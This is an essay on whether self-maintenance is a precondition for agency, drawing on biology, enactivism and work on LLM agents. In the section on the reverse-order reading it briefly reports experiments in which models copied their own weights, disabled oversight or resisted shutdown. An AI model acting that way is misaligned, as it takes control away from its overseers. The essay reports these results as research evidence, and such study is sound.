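# Whether persistent self-maintenance is a precondition for the emergence of agency

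## What the claim says and four ways to read it

Agency is the capacity to act toward goals. A fox hunting a vole has it, and so does a person saving for a house; engineers now also use the word for software that books travel or repairs code. Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers hold that agency depends on self-maintenance, the activity by which a system preserves the conditions it needs to keep existing. A living cell, for example, rebuilds its membrane, takes in food and expels waste, and dies if it stops. The view can mean that a system must maintain itself before it can have goals of its own, or before it can learn to plan far ahead. These are different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

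*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's long history. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Claude Bernard argued that all vital processes serve to keep the body's internal environment constant. Later physiologists called this homeostasis, meaning that variables such as temperature or blood sugar are kept within bounds. In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, explained purposeful behaviour by feedback, in which a system compares its present state with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wanted to explain the autonomy of the living cell, which feedback alone did not seem to capture. In the early 1970s they proposed autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes makes the components and the boundary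 that constitute it.

Feedback and self-production are easy to confuse. A thermostat has a feedback loop, since the heater warms the room and the warm room switches off the heater, but nothing in that loop makes the sensor or the switch. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes the enzymes. This arrangement, in which a system produces or maintains the parts that make it work, is called closure, though theorists dispute its exact formal condition. In living things, closure goes with precariousness, which means that the system falls apart unless it keeps acting. Unlike a stone, a cell has to work to stay viable, that is, within the range of states in which it can go on existing.

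Planning means choosing present actions by their predicted later consequences. It requires a world model, which is an internal means of predicting what follows from an action. The planning horizon is how far ahead consequences are taken into account. A long-horizon task requires many dependent steps. Even if each of a hundred steps has a 99 percent chance of going right, a system that cannot repair errors completes the whole task only about 37 percent of the time. Many artificial systems acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, which sets the effective horizon. With a factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

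### Two uses of the word "agency"

Computer scientists have worked with a loose notion of agency for decades. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook called an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, and Andrea Roli's version of the book's lecture slides lists thermostats beside humans and robots. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. Their definition requires more of an autonomous agent, which must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect by its actions what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it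 again. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass. Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat because they thought any definition risks odd results at its extremes.

Persistence appears repeatedly in this literature. Franklin and Graesser say every agent has four properties, one of which is being "temporally continuous", meaning that it is a continuously running process. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, described a "weak notion of agency" that something like a UNIX process, an ordinary running program, could meet if it also communicated, reacted to changes and took the initiative. In *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, weak agency consists of control of one's own state, reactivity and persistence, and only strong agency involves goals.

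The current usage is stricter about goals and memory. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by a goal specification, a generator that works out courses of action at run time, a memory that lasts between interactions, and an interface to an environment. By this standard, a language model that maps one prompt to one response and retains nothing is not an agent. The same model can become part of one when engineers run it in a loop with tools and memory, which is known as an LLM agent. Foster counts persistence among the marks of such systems, but this persistence does not involve self-production. A process and its stored state persist because an operating system, a power supply and a human staff keep the process running. Foster worries that shutting an agent down would lose its accumulated context and learned strategies, and part of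 the remedy is to save a copy.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour do. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. This again excludes the thermostat, which cannot adapt. They call this autonomy in means, as distinct from autonomy in ends, where a system generates its own goals.

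The biological tradition focuses on autonomy in ends. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) found most computer-science definitions incomplete because they use terms such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. Under their own definition, an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity, is an active source of its interaction with them, and regulates that interaction by norms that its own organization generates. In their examples, a kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standard, but the mother does the acting. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement but does not regulate it by any norm of their own. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions because it moves itself and the movement supports the chemistry that keeps it alive.

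The two traditions disagree mainly about where the standard of success comes from. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with enactivism, the school that ties mind to the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. The paper grants that reinforcement learning captures something of what norms do, since evaluation is built into the learner's continuing interaction with its environment. But a reward function normally comes from a designer, while on the enactive account the norm itself arises from the agent's need to keep itself going.

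Some accounts within the biological camp require more than self-maintenance for agency. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes, from goal-directedness, which they describe as maintenance biased toward staying viable. They place the start of agency later, when the system also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. They object that a definition based on stability alone cannot distinguish a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, since all four can show stable or recurrent behaviour.

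### Four things called self-maintenance

Like "agency", "self-maintenance" has no single meaning. Writers on this question use it for at least four activities, and a system can perform one without the others.

Self-production means making one's own material parts, as a cell does. Bodily regulation means keeping a body's internal variables within bounds, regardless of what made the body. Survival behaviour is outward action that keeps the system in existence, such as fleeing a predator. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before the battery dies also shows survival behaviour, though it makes none of its own parts. Task continuity means keeping one's goals and working memory in order during a task.

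Recent writing on AI agents emphasizes task continuity. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) goes further, arguing that a single action cannot reveal agency because it does not show whether the system is maintaining a commitment. Neither criterion requires the system to make or repair anything physical.

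An argument can therefore be sound for one of these activities and fail for another. For example, a system that loses track of its aim or of what it has already done will fail at a task with many dependent steps. One could argue that a system that completes such tasks must maintain something about itself across the steps, and that self-maintenance is therefore a precondition for long-horizon agency. This conclusion follows if "self-maintenance" means task continuity, though it is then close to a truism. It does not follow if the term means self-production, because a text file can hold the aim and the record of progress, and the program that writes the file need not produce any of its own parts.

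The argument that an agent's norms come from within depends on self-maintenance meaning self-production, so it doesn't carry over when self-maintenance means task continuity. A bacterium that fails to find sugar starves, which gives some reason to call this a failure for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks. An LLM agent that loses its to-do list has also failed, but by the standard of a list that a user's request supplied.

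*Does robust agency require a self?* (2025), an essay that circulated on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily the senses are confused. It argues that robust, general agency in changing or hostile environments requires actively maintaining a "self" distinct from the environment. It cites autopoiesis in cells and self-regulation in bacteria as support, then extends the argument to language models, whose learned connections would have to stay coherent while they keep adapting. That requirement may well be real, but it concerns memory and learning, and bacterial metabolism supports it only by analogy.

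Theorists disagree about what counts as self-production. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues do not mention being alive, and their 2009 paper allows for norms of self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, likewise allow that mental or sensorimotor life can ground agency. So a defender of the biological view need not require metabolism, only some organization that sustains itself and sets its own norms. Theorists also disagree about whether software could have such an organization. Rubin and colleagues argue that the loops in today's LLM agents do not regenerate the conditions that make those loops possible, since the objectives, hardware and energy all come from outside. Eric Schwitzgebel, writing about consciousness in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI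 System*, argues that engineers could design a standard AI system to be autopoietic in a minimal sense. This conflicts with the position of Rubin and colleagues, who extend their conclusion from language models to algorithmic procedures in general.

### The four readings

With the terms apart, the claim that agency requires self-maintenance can mean four things.

On the definitional reading, the word "agent" applies only to things that maintain themselves. A chess program is therefore not an agent, however well it plays. A machine that planned a year ahead without any self-maintenance would not refute the definition, because its defenders could agree that the machine plans and deny that it acts on its own account. The definition would be a bad one if it excluded clear cases, admitted absurd ones, or drew a line that explained nothing about how the things on either side behave. Barandiaran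 and colleagues accept a test of this sort, since they offer their definition as a proposal that empirical and modelling results may force them to revise.

On the developmental reading, by contrast, planning will not develop unless self-maintenance comes first in time. A single clear example of a system that plans without having first maintained itself would be enough to refute this prediction in its general form. Much depends on whether "first" means earlier in the life of the same individual or earlier in the line of its ancestors. A defender faced with a machine that plans may also reply that the machine learned from text that self-maintaining people wrote, so self-maintenance did come first somewhere in the causal history. No machine that people build could refute that version, but an engineer could no longer use it to decide what to put into the machine.

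The more modest facilitation reading holds that self-maintenance makes agency or planning easier to acquire, or more robust, but is not required. A single machine that plans without maintaining itself would therefore not refute it. Testing it would take a controlled comparison of two systems matched in size, training and information, only one of which has to maintain itself. It would count against the reading if the self-maintaining system learned no faster and handled surprises no better across a fair range of tasks. The LessWrong essay uses the word "requires", which fits a stronger reading, but it concedes that a narrow system such as the Go program AlphaGo may need no self, and it calls its own hypothesis speculative. Its arguments concern adaptation under pressure and would support facilitation at least as well as necessity.

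On the reverse-order reading, goal pursuit and planning come first, and self-preservation follows as a means, since a system that has been switched off can no longer reach most goals. Here self-maintenance means only survival behaviour. Miehling and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which some models, given the opportunity, tried to copy their own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) or disabled oversight that stood in the way of a goal. Boddy and Joseph cite resistance to shutdown. These results fit the reading, but a model trained on human writing might imitate a human reluctance to die without working out that survival serves its goals. A better test would vary whether survival serves the goal. If self-preservation is a means, it should fade when survival no longer helps, and it should strengthen as the system gets better at foreseeing consequences. Capable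 planners that ignored their own survival even when it plainly served their goals would count against the reading.

Some of these positions are compatible. Someone can reserve the word "agent" for self-producing systems and also expect a machine outside that class to resist shutdown to finish a task. The conflict is between the reverse-order reading and the general form of the developmental one. If even one system planned before it began to protect itself, self-maintenance is not a universal precondition for planning.

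### Seven cases

A precondition is a necessary condition, meaning that the thing in question never occurs without it. This differs from a sufficient condition, which guarantees that the thing occurs.

| Case | Makes its own parts | Regulates its own body | Acts so as to survive | Keeps goals and working memory in order | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No, though its heat draws in fuel and air | No | No | No | None |
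| Thermostat | No | No; it regulates a room | No | Holds one set point | None |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes; swims toward food | Barely; a brief chemical memory | None known |
| Plant | Yes | Yes | Yes; by growth and chemical defence | No clear case | Little or none |
| Newborn child | Yes | Partly; others supply warmth | Partly; cries and sucks | Very little | Very little |
| Chess program | No | No | No | Yes, for the length of a game | Deep, within fixed rules |
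| LLM agent | No | No | Not by design; sometimes in tests | Yes, with help from surrounding software | Substantial, on open-ended tasks |

The bacterium and the plant produce themselves fully but plan little or not at all, so self-production is not sufficient for planning. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also notes that many living systems persist with little forward-looking control, and adds that many controlled systems act without being able to persist on their own. The candle flame helps sustain the conditions of its own burning, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent, which suggests that agency requires more than this minimal self-maintenance.

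The newborn is a harder case. A newborn maintains its body but barely plans, which again shows that self-maintenance does not guarantee planning at a given moment. But the child will plan in a few years, and observing it at one moment cannot show whether the earlier regulation made the later planning possible or only kept the child alive while something else made it possible.

The bottom two rows bear on whether self-maintenance is necessary for planning. A chess program searches through sequences of moves and replies and chooses by where they lead, which is planning in any ordinary sense. It does nothing to keep itself in existence, so the unrestricted claim that planning needs self-production, bodily regulation or survival behaviour is false. But programmers gave the chess program its world model ready-made, in the form of the rules. Foster observes that classical planners in general presuppose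 such a model, whereas the newer agents have to work out while acting which observations matter and what a tool will do. A defender of the developmental reading can therefore limit the claim to this open-ended kind of planning. The LLM agent is then the relevant test case, and how far ahead such agents can plan has to be measured.

No animal could provide the same test of whether agency requires self-maintenance, because every animal that plans also makes its own parts, regulates its body and descends from ancestors that did so. Machines allow an imperfect comparison with a planner that doesn't maintain itself. An LLM agent still depends on maintenance, since it stops within moments if the power fails, but people and other machines do that work, whereas the claim under examination requires the system to do it itself.

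## Arguments that agency depends on self-maintenance

The main argument for the definitional reading starts from the thought that an action, unlike a mere movement, can go well or badly. Step by step, it runs:

1. An action can succeed or fail, so anything that acts must answer to some norm of success.
2. If a system acts on its own account, the norm must belong to the system itself and not just to a designer or an observer.
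3. A norm belongs to a system only if something is at stake for the system, so that the outcome is good or bad for it.
4. Only a precarious system that maintains itself has anything at stake.
5. Therefore only a self-maintaining system acts on its own account, and nothing else is an agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) treats the possibility of failure as part of acting toward a goal. Soto and Sonnenschein recall the French anatomist Xavier Bichat's remark that rocks and planets do not get ill and that only living beings can be normal or pathological. A clock can run slow, but only by the standard of people who want to know the time, so the argument also requires that the norm belong to the system itself. Soto and Sonnenschein raise the same difficulty about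 AI, where it is unclear whether the machine or its maker should judge what counts as success.

### From self-production to a stake

When Maturana and Varela introduced autopoiesis, they took purposes to be something an observer adds. The idea of a stake comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who in the 1960s described an organism as something that keeps its form only by constantly exchanging its matter. Because it must do this to exist, Jonas held, its own existence is a concern for it. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas adds that an organism owns its identity, while an artifact's identity is lent to it by people. A set of gears is one clock because people have a use for clocks, but a cell keeps itself apart from its surroundings regardless of anyone's interest. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela combined autopoiesis with Jonas's account and argued that self-production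 gives organisms purposes of their own.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, saw a gap in this account. Self-production is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps its organization going or dies. A bacterium whose sugar is running out still produces itself, so self-production alone cannot explain why it is doing worse than before. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity of a system to regulate itself with respect to the limits of viability, beyond which it dies. Near those limits, an adaptive system responds differently depending on whether it is drifting toward them or away from them, and it acts to reverse any drift toward them. This allows for degrees of better and worse, and for a response before the damage is done. Self-production does not guarantee adaptivity, because a cell could in principle rebuild its parts at a fixed rate without ever correcting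 such a drift.

### Objections to the argument from norms

The weakest step in the argument is from being precarious to having something at stake. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) take this step in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, where they argue that the right thing for an organism to do is, at a minimum, whatever keeps it alive, and that true motivation can come only from fragility and mortality. But that a cell will cease to exist unless it feeds is a causal fact, just as it is a causal fact that a candle flame will go out unless wax keeps reaching it. To conclude that feeding is good for the cell, one also needs a reason to treat the cell's continued existence as a standard for judging what it does.

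In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that we can legitimately say what an organism's activity is for because its effects help determine the conditions of the organism's own existence. They add that this circularity is sufficient only when the system produces its own constraints. Their account explains well why a heart has a function and a pebble does not. It is less clear whether it also shows that anything matters to a bacterium. Someone who thinks bacteria have concerns only in a metaphorical sense can still accept the whole account of function.

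People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with staying alive, and some die for them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefit to offspring and other relatives, and sets human suicide aside as a curious exception. Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer. On their view, a person is also a self-sustaining network of habits, and this identity, more than metabolism, gives a philosopher a reason to get a sentence right. This answer covers the human cases, but if a pattern of behaviour can have norms because it keeps itself going, then lacking a metabolism is not enough to rule out agency in software. To rule it out, a defender of the self-maintenance argument would have to show that no program could have self-sustaining habits of the relevant kind.

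Daniel Dennett rejected the demand that a system's norms belong to it in some deeper sense. Bourrat and Barron (2026) summarize his view in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. One can predict a system from its physical make-up, from its function, or from the beliefs and goals one ascribes to it. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance, and held that its success in prediction and explanation is normally enough to justify it. The easiest way to predict a strong chess program is to suppose that it wants to win and will find a good move, and for Dennett that is reason enough to ascribe the goal. Jaeger and colleagues reply that the intentional stance merely encourages people to treat things *as if* they had agency. Both sides can agree about every move the program will make and still disagree about whether there is a further fact about its agency,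 so evidence about how well a machine plans cannot settle the dispute.

Functionalists reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define mental capacities by the role that internal states play, whatever the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this position but concede that language models easily count as agents under it. Someone who reads a forecast of rain and concludes that an umbrella would help has made the kind of inference that functionalists consider characteristic of minds. A language model can make the same inference, and on this view it hardly matters that it needs a person to pick up the umbrella.

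The philosophers of AI Patrick Butlin and Leonard Dung do not make self-maintenance a condition of agency. Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learners, which come to favour certain outputs because of what those outputs led to before, can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning, so a system can have much of one and little of another.

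Defenders of the argument from norms will answer that a designer chose the program's reward, but natural selection likewise gave animals appetites they didn't choose. A better defence is that sugar is good for a bacterium now because its chemistry runs on sugar, whereas a program that collects no reward runs just as well. This difference is real, but the defence doesn't show that it affects the ability to choose actions by their consequences, which a learner could exercise under either kind of norm.

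Some theorists have instead tried to explain mathematically what is at stake for a living system. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle treats a persisting system as if it were acting to stay in the states it expects to occupy. If this captured what is special about life, perception, action and self-preservation would all be aspects of one process. López-Díaz and Gershenson, citing the philosopher Kathryn Nave, object that the description does not distinguish systems that produce their own boundaries and constraints from those that do not, since it may also fit pendulums, power grids and candles. A cell soon ceases to be a cell when its chemistry stops, but a pendulum at rest is still a pendulum, so a description that fits both misses the precariousness on which the argument from norms depends.

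### Closure of constraints

Mossio and Bich's answer relies on a special kind of circle, so it needs a test to distinguish that circle from others. Maturana and Varela did not provide one. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue that autopoietic theory does not make clear how a living system differs in principle from the many other cycles of transformation in nature. To solve this, they distinguish processes, the changes going on in a system, from constraints, which channel those changes.

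Take a process in which A turns into B, over some time scale. An object C is a constraint on the process if it meets two conditions:

- C makes a difference to how A turns into B.
- C itself stays the same, in the relevant respects, over that time scale.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction does not consume it. Over a longer period the enzyme decays and the cell has to replace it, so the enzyme is a constraint on the shorter time scale and a product on the longer one. One constraint depends on another when the second acts on a process that produces or repairs the first.

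A set of constraints has closure if every member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. A finite closed set always contains a loop, because if one starts from any constraint in the set and keeps tracing back to another member it depends on, one must eventually return to a constraint already on the path.

The standard example is the living cell, which Jaeger takes from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. Enzymes make the cell's proteins and lipids, including the transporter proteins that carry substances across the membrane. The transporters keep the chemical conditions inside the cell within narrow limits, and the enzymes fold into their working shape only under those conditions. The enzymes, transporters and internal conditions therefore depend on one another in a closed loop. This closure doesn't make the cell a sealed system, because energy and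 matter constantly flow through it.

Montévil and Mossio contrast this with a ball rolling down an inclined plane. The plane shapes the ball's path, but the rolling does not produce or preserve the plane. They also point out that a computer's parts do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart, whereas an organism's parts typically depend on the whole for their existence.

However, the formal condition is too broad to be a criterion for agency. An LLM agent might keep a to-do list and a file of notes, and consult each when updating the other. Each file then constrains the process that renews the other, so the pair satisfies the condition as stated. A defender can exclude this case by requiring the closed set to include whatever makes the process possible, such as the model's weights and the processor. That amendment is reasonable, but it adds a requirement about material parts that mutual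 dependence alone does not contain. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected more generally that many simple systems nobody would call living show closure of constraints. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure is necessary or sufficient for being a biological system. They aimed to define closure and to give biologists a tool for drawing boundaries between interacting systems.

### The three conditions and ChatGPT

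Barandiaran and colleagues turned the argument from norms into three conditions for agency that one can check case by case: individuality, interactional asymmetry (being the active source of one's interactions with the environment) and normativity. They combine these to define an agent as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with the environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

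Their case for individuality is a regress argument. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody uses them as one. If every system's boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer's own boundary would depend on another observer, and so on without end. The regress stops only at a system that sets its own boundary. This argument gives good reason to think that some such systems exist, but less reason to deny agency to things whose boundaries observers draw, because it concerns what makes something an individual rather than what makes it able to act.

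Interactional asymmetry proved difficult to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird steers toward its target while the wind does nearly all the work. A statistical proposal is that changes inside the agent should precede changes in its surroundings and help predict them. The usual measures of this relationship assume that the data's statistics stay constant and that interactions are only weakly nonlinear, but living things often violate both assumptions.

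Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, applies the same conditions to physical patterns. When a thin layer of liquid is heated from below, rolling currents called Bénard cells can form spontaneously and help sustain themselves by carrying heat upward. A tornado sustains itself similarly and can destroy a town. But the currents vanish when the heating stops, the tornado disperses when the weather changes, and neither can prevent this. On Barandiaran's account, an agent must actively control some of the conditions it depends on. Robots don't qualify either, because they need people to design and maintain them.

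Barandiaran and Almendros then test ChatGPT against each condition. They judge that it fails on individuality because people and external tools keep it in existence. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. They judge that ChatGPT also fails on normativity, because the error function that guided its training came from outside and nothing it does puts its own existence at risk. A language model can often find a mistake when someone asks about it but carries on past the mistake when nobody does, which they see as a symptom of this failure.

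The evidence that language models meet the condition of interactional asymmetry is mixed. A language model responds to a prompt and in that sense never starts anything. But it also takes in its own output as further input, and engineers can add memory, tools and planning routines that give it more influence over what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model without these additions to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves himself to act. They conclude that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", something like a library that talks. Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people with purposes wrote the text the model was trained on.

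The unnoticed mistake is now the most outdated part of this case. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that developers now often build planning and self-evaluation into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. But a model that catches its errors unprompted would still fail their condition of normativity, because being wrong would still have no consequences for the model. Their verdict depends on who keeps the system going and who sets its standards, and better performance changes neither. They say they are testing for something more fundamental than performance. Even if their verdict is correct, it gives no reason to expect a language model to plan badly.

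### Jaeger's case against algorithmic agents

Jaeger makes the bolder claim that the lack of agency limits what algorithms can do. The argument rests on three differences between organisms and algorithms. First, organisms manufacture themselves and so set their own basic goal of staying alive, whereas an algorithm's goals always come, however indirectly, from the people who wrote it, chose its data or defined its task. Second, organisms do not separate software from hardware. Third, organisms live in a "large world" of scarce, ambiguous cues and poorly defined problems, while an algorithm works in a "small world" that its code and data define completely.

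A computer program can run on many machines and does not build any of them. In a cell, the genome specifies the enzymes that read and copy it, so the part that resembles software produces the part that resembles hardware. Those enzymes also have to fold, which depends on conditions throughout the cell that no gene specifies. Soto and Sonnenschein make a related argument that an organism's functions depend on the particular materials it is made of, whereas a hammer can be made of any material that allows it to hammer.

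Jaeger allows that a computer can imitate self-production. Researchers have long known how to generate self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple local rules, and some programs can rewrite their own rules as they run. But Jaeger argues that current AI does not work this way, and that a simulation of a living system would still be incomplete. The mathematical argument for that incompleteness goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. If the argument is right, a program cannot fully reproduce an organism, but it might still be able to plan.

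Jaeger draws on the idea of the large world to argue that algorithms cannot manage some parts of general intelligence, such as common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and forming new representations. Other parts, such as reasoning, problem solving and learning, can be at least partly formalized. The reason Jaeger and colleagues give in their 2024 paper is that an organism must work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem, and relevance depends on its goals. To a paramecium, water is like syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices the viscosity and needs a streamlined body. They argue that a system with no goals of its own never faces the problem of relevance.

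The argument shows that judging relevance requires a goal, but not that the goal must come from the judge's own metabolism. Someone running an errand for a neighbour can tell which shops and streets matter, even though the errand serves the neighbour's purposes. An advocate could reply that the helper is alive and has learned what matters by living, but this is a claim about how the skill develops and needs separate evidence.

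The evidence on what machines can do has gone against Jaeger. Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree that language models are not agents, report that the models have passed common-sense tests designed to be hard for machines, can explain jokes, and can pick up a task from a few examples. Jaeger can describe this as mimicry, and does expect algorithms to outdo people at particular tasks. But if handling ambiguity successfully also counts as mimicry, Jaeger's claim no longer predicts that machines will fail at anything, and it becomes a version of the definitional reading.

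### A test of isolation and relocation

Bourrat and Barron ask which biological entities are candidates for having goals, leaving aside what an agent really is. They propose a thought experiment in which we isolate an entity, move it elsewhere in its normal environment, and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. If it would, it is a candidate, but if it could do so only after someone put it back in a particular place in a larger system, any goals belong to that system.

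The results match the usual levels of biological organization only loosely. A human gene fails because a cell will not copy stray DNA that lacks a starting point for replication. A whole chromosome has such starting points and does better within the nucleus, but it fails elsewhere in the cell. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to other places in the genome. Some pass because they encode the proteins they need for copying, and others pass only when their neighbours supply those proteins. Free-living cells pass easily, while long motor neurons do not. A skin graft dies without a blood supply, and most organs need careful reconnection. Most whole organisms pass, and so does a honey bee hive, which beekeepers move routinely.

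The result of the test depends on what counts as the normal environment, and Bourrat and Barron accept that this choice is partly arbitrary. Organoids, which are miniature organs grown from stem cells, are an awkward case because they survive well in a laboratory. Bourrat and Barron respond that if the whole laboratory counts as the environment, an organoid placed at random on a bench would die, so organoids fail the test, as organs do.

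Bourrat and Barron confine their test to biology. If we apply it to software, a file of model weights resembles the gene, since it does nothing until another program loads it. Like a retrotransposon, which copies itself within a cell, a computer worm comes closer to passing because it copies itself from machine to machine. But an LLM agent built on those weights may plan much more than a worm, which may not plan at all. The test therefore identifies what sustains itself but is a poor guide to foresight, because Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction. They note that a cheetah's goal could equally be described as catching its prey or producing offspring, and they set aside the question of how far ahead a goal lies.

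They treat the usefulness of explaining something by its goals as a separate question. It is useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood, even though the heart fails the test. Such explanations can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees exist to serve their queen, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

Some biologists doubt that the concept of agency is useful in research. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne subtitled their 2025 paper on biological agency "A concept without a research program". López-Díaz and Gershenson cite them when they complain that biologists often use "agency" as a label for behaviour they do not yet understand, in a way that no experiment could refute. This criticism applies to broad claims about agency. For example, in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024), Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé hold that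 there is no life without agency and count metabolism itself as an exercise of it. If every living process is agency, a biologist learns nothing new about an organism by finding agency in it. The criticism applies less to closure of constraints, because a biologist can check whether one part of a cell depends on another without deciding whether the cell is an agent.

### From closure to planning

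López-Díaz and Gershenson try to answer the complaint by proposing measurable signs for the conditions they distinguish. In their account, agency begins with anticipation that arises from within the system. To autonomy, goal-directedness and agency they add a fourth condition, open-endedness, which is the capacity to change what future viability depends on, such as what the system can sense, what it can do, and what counts as doing well.

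López-Díaz and Gershenson arrange these conditions in a partial order. They start from a diagram of a self-constructing system, in which some relations stand for the fabrication of components and others for their assembly into working parts. They then delete chosen relations to obtain weaker systems. One system ranks above another if it has all of the other's relations and at least one more. If each has a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks higher. For example, a system with relations *a* and *b* ranks above one that has only *a*, but cannot be compared with one that has *a* and *c*. They stress that the order records structure, not the sequence in which these capacities evolved.

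López-Díaz and Gershenson place the start of agency after autonomy and goal-directedness only on what they call the focal biological route. They describe all four conditions as defeasible, meaning that exceptions can overturn them, allow for important side cases, and intend the framework to cover artificial systems. A machine might anticipate the effects of its actions, which a simple cell can't do, without regenerating its own parts as the cell does. Such a machine could fall outside the biological sequence instead of at an earlier stage of it. A theory can therefore base agency on self-production and still allow for anticipation in systems that don't produce themselves.

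They are less fair to their predecessors. They direct their objection about flames and thermostats partly at Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 definition already excludes thermostats by requiring a system to establish its own individuality and norms. The real disagreement is about anticipation, which that definition does not list as a separate condition.

Most other accounts also add anticipation separately and do not derive planning from self-maintenance. Soto and Sonnenschein say an agent has to anticipate outcomes as it chooses among options. Jaeger says self-manufacture is not sufficient for agency, because an organism also needs internal models that predict the results of its actions. Rosslenbroich and colleagues find agency in every cell, but they treat the pursuit of preconceived goals as a further level and associate it especially with the human brain.

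López-Díaz and Gershenson come closest to trying. They argue that a closed organization is already anticipatory once we account for the different speeds of its processes. A rough example is a cell that makes new enzymes before the old ones have all decayed, so that its current activity meets a later need. But the cell need not compare possible futures or choose between actions based on where each would lead. Jaeger says explicitly that the "models" in simple organisms may be no more than evolved mechanisms, such as the one that steers a bacterium toward food, and need not involve any representation. In that case, natural selection has already determined which responses work, and the individual bacterium inherits them.

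Planning requires a system to use predictions about alternatives that it may never have tried. An argument that self-maintenance must come first would have to show that no system can acquire such predictions without it. The argument from norms does not address this, because it concerns whose goals a system serves. It could show that self-maintenance is part of the definition of agency without supporting the claim that agency can develop only in systems that maintain themselves. Researchers have found planning inside trained networks that do not maintain themselves.

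### The argument from hostile environments

A more practical argument, which avoids the question of whose norms count, is that an agent must maintain a self to last long in a world where others work against it. In many contests, from predator and prey to financial trading, opponents learn to predict a fixed strategy and exploit it, so an agent's knowledge can quickly become useless. The agent has to keep adapting, and it has to decide how much thought each problem deserves, since thinking takes time and so does recovering from a hasty mistake. According to the argument, only something that bears these consequences itself can weigh them properly. An agent also consists of many parts that could conflict, and a maintained self keeps them coordinated, much as a firm saves its members from negotiating every task afresh.

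Chess programs show that the point about costs is too strong. In a timed game, a program must decide how long to think about each move. It loses if it runs out of time, and its opponent will exploit any weakness in its play. Losing does the program no harm, but it can still manage its time well. It needs only a time limit and a measure of how much further thought is likely to help, both of which someone else can supply.

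The point about coordination is stronger. A system that changes as it learns could lose old skills or start working against its earlier decisions, so it needs a safeguard. But the safeguard can be outside the system, such as a stored list of aims, and engineers can test each change before adopting it.

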